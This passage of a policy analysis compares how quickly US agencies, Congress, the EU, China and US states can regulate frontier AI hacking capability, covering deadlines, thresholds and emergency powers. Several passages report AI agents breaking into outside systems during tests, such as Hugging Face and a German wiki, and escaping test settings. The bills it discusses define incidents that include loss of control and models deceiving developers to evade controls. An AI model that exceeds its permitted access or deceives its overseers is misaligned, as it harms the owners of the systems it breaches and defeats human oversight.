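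The directive CISA adopted was more selective than the plan reported in the press. The deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that three or more of these risk factors trigger the three-day limit, as AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports. If all four are present, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies get longer to fix other flaws, up to 60 days, and can leave the least urgent until the system's next major upgrade.

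CISA tested the scheme on one large agency's flaws. About 1% fell under the three-day limit, and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), Butera said CISA had also discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies beforehand and had rejected a 24-hour limit because it wanted one that agencies could meet. This was a very small consultation, but it addressed the most important question, which was how much extra work the deadline would create.

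Others doubt that agencies can comply. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures that support him. Organisations of all kinds fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days. In Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the law firm Wiley describes the timelines as "bordering on unrealistic". It adds that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using before CISA has added them to the catalogue. AI models that find zero-days will make both situations more common.

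Even this directive takes full effect only 180 days after issue. Agencies had 60 days to revise their procedures and have until 7 December 2026 to meet the deadlines. At current rates, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of two to three in 180 days. Agencies need time to buy tools and reassign staff, so a shorter transition might have set a deadline they couldn't meet. But the long transition means nobody yet knows whether they can meet the three-day deadline.

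The directive will also apply to some private companies. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies must also review their contracts with companies that run systems for them. The government can thus impose a standard on its suppliers without a new regulation, but a hospital or water company that isn't a supplier doesn't have to follow it.

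CISA can also revise the deadlines easily. The new directive replaced two older ones, from 2019 and 2021, and CISA plans to reassess the timelines every fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov. Of the measures here, the directive is the best suited to a capability that doubles within months, but it has the narrowest reach.

### What the speed cost

Quality suffered most clearly in the second pipeline directive. TSA was able to fix that directive in about a year because it regulated a small group of companies that it could talk to individually, and because each directive had to be renewed anyway. A rule for a dozen frontier AI developers would also cover few enough companies to talk to individually, but it would come up for renewal only if it included an expiry date.

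An expiry date creates the risk that a programme will end through inaction. The chemical programme ended because Congress had to renew it and did not, whereas the executive branch can renew TSA's directives by itself. A safer design would make the agency's rule expire, so that officials have to reconsider it, but leave the underlying power permanent.

Politics and expiry weakened these fast measures more than court rulings did, so the cases don't suggest that courts generally strike such measures down. But export rules and directives to agencies are largely shielded from lawsuits, and pipeline operators had to keep working with the agency that regulated them, which gave them a reason not to sue. A rule on the release of AI models would probably have neither protection. The companies it restrained could lose billions, so its opponents would have a strong reason to challenge the government's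 claim that it had good cause to skip public comment.

### Would a jump in AI cyber capability be good cause?

Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down an interim rule on captioned telephones for deaf people. The Federal Communications Commission had said the fund paying for the service was about to run out. The court accepted that a financial emergency might be good cause but found too little evidence of one in the record.

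Security agencies have had more success in court. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the same court upheld rules, issued without prior comment, for revoking the licences of pilots the government considered security threats. The rules came 16 months after the attacks of September 2001, so the government did not have to act within days to skip comment. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed a vaccination rule for health workers to proceed without prior comment. It found that the two months officials spent writing the rule did not disprove their claim of urgency.

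To justify skipping public comment on an AI rule, an agency could now cite specific evidence, such as AISI's Zero Energy result of December 2026 and the summer's break-ins by AI models. It could also argue that waiting might defeat the rule's purpose, since a developer that reads a proposal to restrict open-weight models can publish its model's parameters before the rule takes effect, and nobody can recall them afterwards. This is a stronger reason than urgency alone, because the notice itself could cause the harm.

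The government's opponents could fairly point out that no security team defended AISI's network and that the models started with a foothold inside it. A harder problem for the government is that growth in these capabilities is no surprise. AISI has published doubling times since November 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. An agency that watched the trend for a year and then declared an emergency would have to explain what had changed. A judge could reasonably conclude that the agency had time to ask for comments and chose not to.

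Whether a court would find good cause for issuing a rule before public comment therefore depends on what the rule requires. Suppose an agency required developers, for one year, to notify it before publishing the parameters of any model that passes a specified hacking test, and took comments while the rule was in force. A court would probably find good cause if the agency issued the rule soon after a specific test result. It would be much less likely to do so for a permanent licensing system, because taking a year for comment first would do little harm to a system meant to last for decades.

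Good cause lets an agency skip public comment, but it does not give the agency power over AI models. Even in a real emergency, the rule would be unlawful without a statute granting that power. Congress could settle both questions by granting the power and telling the agency to begin with an interim final rule, as it did for chemical plants in 2006.

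## Deadlines and updating powers in the US frontier AI bills

The main AI bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give the Department of Commerce power over frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. A new official in the department would have 180 days to write three sets of rules through ordinary notice and comment, and the bill would not require an interim final rule first. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days. If a first rule on frontier models normally takes two to four years, Commerce would have to work four to eight times as fast as usual.

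### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that has trained or started training such a model must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. The company must also tell Commerce about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think one has happened. These incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

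Larger developers have more duties. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, register with the Commerce Department and pay an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The Canary Institute, which is preparing comments for the sponsors, estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* that about five companies are very large developers.

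The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can qualify, but a long series of smaller break-ins might not, however large the total damage.

If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect when the developer receives it and expire within 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more days to hold it and decide. If both take all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.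 Courts could review a provisional order before the final order is issued only on constitutional grounds. Violating either order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

One argument for creating such a power before it is needed comes from the government's treatment of one AI company. Apparently caught by surprise, the government improvised a heavy-handed response, using powers that nobody designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process. The Institute for Law & AI then urged Congress to legislate.

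The bill's provisions would start at very different times:

| Provision | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Emergency orders, reports on new models, limits on state laws | When the bill becomes law |
| Three sets of rules, and a channel for incident reports | Within 180 days |
| Large developers' risk plans, audits and registration | Within 1 year |
| Verifiers for very large developers | Within 1 year of the first licence, or about 18 months if Commerce grants a licence on day 180 |
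| Verifiers' first reports | Up to 6 months after that |

At current rates, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become 8 to 23 times as long in those 18 months. The emergency power could be used quickly because Congress would write it into the statute, with no further rule needed. The statute also lists what a risk plan must cover, and developers would have to publish one within a year even if Commerce's rules were late. A delay would affect verification most, because Commerce can't license anyone until its licensing rules are in place.

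### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days and review them every year.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as under the FRONTIER Act. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the qualifying incidents as loss of control, or unintended conduct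 that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These figures are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the department could generally order a slowdown or shutdown only after an incident.

The bill may already be out of date. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that occur outside such tests. The bill might therefore not apply to a repeat of that breach. Lieu has also said that the current text would not affect open-weight models, according to his office.

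A third proposal became public on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary can act first and defend the order later. Going to court first would protect a developer from a mistaken order, but it could take too long in an emergency. Evaluators would not need a licence, which would remove one of the slowest steps in the FRONTIER Act but also a government check on their competence and independence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. They have a good case on the emergency power, which would restrain Anthropic among others. The draft would also override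 some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

### Whether agencies would meet the deadlines

The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline leaves Commerce little time to write the rules. If the White House takes three weeks each to review the proposed and final rules, and the public gets 30 days to comment, Commerce has 108 days left to draft three sets of rules and answer the comments. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 90-day deadline, the same steps would leave 18 days, so Homeland Security could hardly finish on time without skipping public comment. Commerce might be tempted to skip it too. The rulemaking procedure that the FRONTIER Act requires has a good-cause exception that allows this, but a developer could then challenge the rules in court.

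Agencies have a poor record with deadlines like these. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that EPA had met only 14% of the deadlines in environmental statutes. In 2012, the law firm Davis Polk found that agencies had missed about 63% of the more than 200 deadlines that had passed under Congress's 2010 overhaul of banking law. The Cato Institute's magazine cited the same law as an example of how fast agencies can work. Both descriptions can be right, because a deadline can speed up a rule that still arrives late, as may have happened with CISA's rule on incident reporting.

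An agency that misses a deadline can usually still issue a valid rule. People harmed by the delay can sue, but courts tend to set a new timetable. In January 2011 Congress gave the FDA 18 months to write rules on preventing contamination in food factories. The agency missed the deadline, an advocacy group sued in 2012, and a judge ruled against the agency in 2013. The final rule appeared in September 2015, more than three years late. A delay of that length would make most technical definitions in an AI rule useless.

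Congress has sometimes used a stronger method, which lawyers call a hammer. In 1984 it told EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates, and it banned burying the untreated waste if EPA missed them. This gave industry a reason to want the rules on time, and EPA largely kept to the schedule. The FRONTIER Act has no hammer, so if its licensing rules are late, very large developers just go without a verifier for longer.

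### The office that would write the rules

The FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in its list of definitions, where it specifies only that the Secretary appoints this official. The bill provides no budget or special hiring powers. The Under Secretary may charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. This official would have to write the rules, review incident reports, license verifiers and settle disputes over what companies may redact from their published reports.

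*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the result "an at-will appointee with no budget". The sponsors' earlier draft, from June, authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the Commerce body that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role. A new office would therefore have to find staff and write its first rules in the same six months, while people who already test these models work elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

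Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and offers a partial reply. He argues that CAISI has no regulatory authority and can supply respected test methods without running the system. He expects private verifiers to do most of the technical work, and separately wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. He explains why CAISI need not be in charge, but not who would draft the licensing rules before any verifier exists.

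Congress could still fund the office through its annual spending bills, so the missing budget may be temporary. Letting the Secretary choose the official saves time, because Senate confirmation could use up much of the 180 days. But the Secretary could dismiss the official just as easily.

The Canary Institute also objects that the office could not investigate, because it would have no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. This criticism is fair for smaller developers but overstated for the very large ones, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and see the verifier's unredacted report and supporting material.

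### A cheaper model that the threshold misses

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. A common estimate is C = 6ND, where C is the number of computing operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the FRONTIER Act covers the model.

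Now suppose a rival with better data and training methods trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, and it gets the same score on every hacking test. An attacker could do the same damage with either model, but training the rival's takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. If the rival has no larger model, it would not have to publish a report or tell anyone about a loss of control, and the Secretary could not suspend its model.

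One way to build such a model is to train it on a larger model's outputs. The threshold counts the computing a developer later uses for fine-tuning, but the definition does not mention the computing used to train the larger model. The bill does address this method in its provisions on emergency orders. Unless the order says otherwise, an emergency order also covers later models that developers train largely on the restricted model's outputs.

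The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because the official must also consider advances in algorithms, which let developers get the same ability from less computing. King and the Canary Institute both want the official to be able to lower it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that an official could not extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. That aim is reasonable, but the restriction prevents the one change that would cover models that need less computing. Even raising the threshold would be slow, because the change could not take effect until 180 days after Commerce publishes the final rule.

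King also identifies a gap in the definition of a very large developer. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test, so one that spends far more than $10 billion on research before it sells anything would escape the verifier. He would apply the rule to any company that passes either test.

A threshold in dollars has a different weakness, because the same training can fall below it when computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then costs about $139 million, which is above the AI Kill Switch Act's limit of $100 million. If the rent falls to $1, the same training costs about $69 million and the bill no longer covers the model. However, Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the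 most powerful AI models*.

### Tested ability as a trigger

King would also let a model qualify by scoring high enough on any of several benchmarks that Commerce chooses and updates. This would cover both models in the example above. If Congress made benchmark scores the only trigger, the law would also exempt a model that used a lot of computing without becoming dangerous.

The drawback is that a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. Somebody would also have to test the models below the computing threshold, and a developer that hopes to avoid regulation has a reason not to test thoroughly.

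The score also depends on the token budget and on whether the model could have seen the flaws in training. A rule would need to specify the budget and require new tasks, and officials would have to replace the tests as models become able to solve them. Officials can still use computing power as an early warning to decide which models to test first, but tested ability is a better basis for deciding which models are dangerous.

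### Broad standards and outside verifiers

The FRONTIER Act sets one broad safety standard instead of detailed rules. Very large developers must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Like a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, this standard can cover new techniques, but it leaves developers unsure how their verifiers will apply it.

The standard also involves more than technical judgement. Fidler and Kristoffersen warn that "cybersecurity" can replace argument about hard choices, and the FRONTIER Act could allow this. A hacking test may help to estimate how likely a model is to cause a blackout, but it can't determine how much risk of a blackout is worth accepting in return for better software. If a verifier settles that question inside a technical assessment, the public may never get to debate it. One reason not to skip the comment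 period on the licensing rules is that it would be a good time for that debate.

Supporters think verifiers can update their methods faster than an agency can update a regulation. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. The bill requires applicants to explain how their tests will keep up with the technology, and Commerce must revoke a licence if the methods become obsolete. Verifiers must report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

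The verifiers' incentives are less reassuring. King expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for slow or incompetent work, but developers might also avoid strict ones, since each developer chooses its own verifier. Fathom wants verifiers to be held accountable for real-world outcomes, but the bill shields them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct. The main penalty is therefore the loss of a licence, which Commerce may hesitate to impose if only two or three verifiers exist.

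Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. As written, the bill lets a verifier recommend corrections, but the Secretary's emergency power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. A developer with a mediocre plan could receive critical reports for years without being ordered to improve it.

### Review dates and expiry dates

OpenAI has called for repeated rulemaking, and both bills contain some version of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review the requirements for risk plans every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. Regular reviews keep an agency from forgetting a rule, but they don't guarantee change, since after a threshold review the Under Secretary need only publish a decision and the reasons for it. At current rates, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow 16- to 64-fold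 in two years, so a review every six months would suit thresholds better.

Repeating the whole procedure is harder. If a typical major rule takes 401 days, an agency that starts one every year will begin each rule before it finishes the previous one. Repeated rulemaking works better when each round changes only a number or a test and leaves the basic duties alone.

An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft's transparency and audit duties, and its broadest limits on state laws, would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Its duties therefore can't lapse through inaction, as the chemical security programme did, but its mistakes, including a threshold that can only rise, will also remain if Congress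 does nothing. The emergency orders largely avoid both problems, because each order expires but the power to issue one does not.

The order in which provisions take effect matters as much as when they expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for relying on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. Overriding state laws is quick, but building the federal replacement takes years, so the country could have neither state nor federal rules in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, since its limits on state laws would start immediately. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, otherwise praised the bill but said it wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

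### Where the bills stand

Neither House bill had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the House could vote on a combined AI package in December. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

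On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change could narrow the gap before the federal duties start, but only if a state law counts as more protective than a federal duty that is not yet in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

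Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January 2027, but the bill was still in committee in late November. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Lieu will join the House leadership, which should help his bill. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats would need Republican votes for either, so losing Obernolte's support could hurt Trahan more than the revisions help her.

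If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027 with its present deadlines, Commerce's rules would be due in late December 2027. If the first licence came at the same time, very large developers would need a verifier by the end of 2028, and the first reports could arrive as late as mid-2029, under the next president. An open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have appeared before the bill was signed.

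## How long the European Union, China and US states took

The European Union, China and California already have binding rules for general-purpose AI models, and New York and Illinois will have them from 1 January 2027. China went from a published draft to a rule in force in four months, while the EU took more than five years to go from a proposal to the power to fine a developer.

### The EU's AI Act

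The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after more than 1,200 people and organisations had commented on an earlier policy paper. The proposal classified AI systems by use and set strict requirements for some, such as software for hiring people or running a power grid. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no fixed use. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal.

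Negotiators for the EU's member states began adding rules for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act in late 2021. The public had already commented on the idea of an AI law, but not on these rules, which are now the part of the Act that matters most for hacking. The European Parliament demanded much more after ChatGPT appeared, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later.

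According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models have four extra duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so the duties could cover a capable model trained with too little computing power to fall under the American bill.

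The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness notes. The extra time for old models matters little here, because developers replace their best models within months. The year without enforcement matters more, because at current rates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grew four- to eightfold during it, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two-thirds of the way through.

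### A code of practice in nine months

The Act does not specify which tests a developer should run. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, asked independent experts to write a code of practice that would supply the detail. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They first met at the end of September 2024 and saw drafts in November, December and March. Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

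The AI Office published the final code on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). That was ten weeks after the date set in the Act and 23 days before the duties began. The number of commitments for the most advanced models fell from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version.

Cyber offence is one of four risks that every developer following the safety chapter must assess. The chapter defines this as helping people carry out large, sophisticated attacks, and mentions automatically discovering vulnerabilities and generating exploits. Mythos Preview did both nine months later, so the definition still fitted. This wording will last, but only because it leaves the hardest judgement to the companies. The code sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous. Each developer defines its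 own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge those decisions.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must prove in some other way that it meets the underlying duties, which are mandatory. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

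The experts who drafted the safety chapter expected it to need frequent revision. In a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, they asked for regular updates and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that take effect immediately. They also wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, which should make it easier to renegotiate.

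### Late standards and a postponement

The older part of the Act, on high-risk uses, went less well. Companies needed technical standards that translate its requirements into specific procedures, but the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 target for producing them. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Businesses worried about that date because they had too few standards and guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

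In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the deadline for high-risk systems. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the lack of standards as a reason for the delay.

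Most national governments were late as well. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their point of contact for supervising AI, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

None of this delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which did not depend on the standards or on national authorities. The amendment took eight months, even though companies and officials both wanted it. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grew by a factor of 2.5 to 4. Tightening a duty over companies' objections would presumably take longer.

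### The AI Office and the cyber-capable models of 2026

The AI Office was not ready for Mythos Preview. It had been looking for a lead scientific adviser since late 2024 and still had none in April 2026, according to Farrell's *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Britain's AISI published its tests of the model within six days of the announcement. Farrell credits AISI's high salaries and quick hiring, but points out that Britain has no enforcement powers. AISI depended on Anthropic's cooperation, while the EU was about to gain the right to demand access.

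The Commission first responded with an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, published on 7 July, which creates no new obligations (Revera, *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Meanwhile, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in late May, but ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

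In late July, days before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-ins by their models. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, the companies had informed them before going public. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post. The officials' account has better support, since Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office.

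The AI Office had appointed a scientific adviser and could call on a panel of 60 outside experts by the time its powers began on 2 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The procedural rules for tests and fines arrived eight days late, on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

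The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. One set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). It covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

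Three weeks is fast for a regulator with new powers. But the Act may not cover the incidents that prompted the questions. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so many experts think it does not apply to break-ins during internal tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a Commission official disagrees and argues that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

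Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's breach involved agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. Bastians and Herbosch consider this breach reportable under the Act but warn that later ones may not be. The clearest example of an unreportable breach would be one caused entirely by an unreleased model.

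The Act is also unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, so developers largely decide which incidents the regulator hears about. It requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code sets a limit of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nobody could show measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no report for another security incident, known as RubyGems.

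### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. It accepted comments for 30 days and issued the final text with six other government departments in July. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. The CAC could move so quickly because cybersecurity and data laws already gave it the power to write such rules, and because it had little reason to fear that a court would strike them down.

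The text changed substantially in those four months, mostly in the companies' favour:

- The draft covered the development of models as well as their use. The final version applies only to services for the public in China and exempts research and internal use.
- The draft made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version requires effective steps to improve it.
- The CAC dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, along with a requirement to verify users' identities and a set of fixed fines.

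The CAC did not publish replies to the comments, so outsiders can't tell which changes commenters prompted. The other departments may have prompted some of the changes, since several are responsible for economic growth or technology. An American agency would have had to explain its changes, which would have taken more time.

Chinese officials call a text "interim" (*zanxing*) when they regard it as provisional and expect to revise it with experience. The term has a different meaning in an American interim final rule. The measures have no expiry date, and the CAC had not replaced them by the end of 2025, so a company could not safely treat them as temporary.

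China's generative AI rules barely concern hacking. Most of their provisions deal with chatbot output, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Providers must stop illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities. This reporting duty helps explain why *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI by July 2025. But a duty to report illegal output would not make a developer disclose that its model could break into networks.

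China's stricter cyber rules apply to software flaws and attacks whether or not AI is involved. Since September 2021, companies have had two days to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in their own products. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a significant incident. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in very general terms for monitoring the risks of AI. At the end of 2025, China had no binding rule requiring developers to test a model's hacking ability before release.

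### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and published the final version in June. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January, and in July he added duties for developers that drew on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties therefore took effect less than six months after Wiener added them to the bill, though work on the vetoed bill had started in early 2024.

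New York's RAISE Act took longer. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

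The Illinois Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 22 May 2026 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI endorsed the bill. The law is the first in any state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but that requirement takes effect only in January 2028, a year after the law's other requirements, according to Latham & Watkins. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three state laws together have become a national standard in practice, although Congress could still override them.

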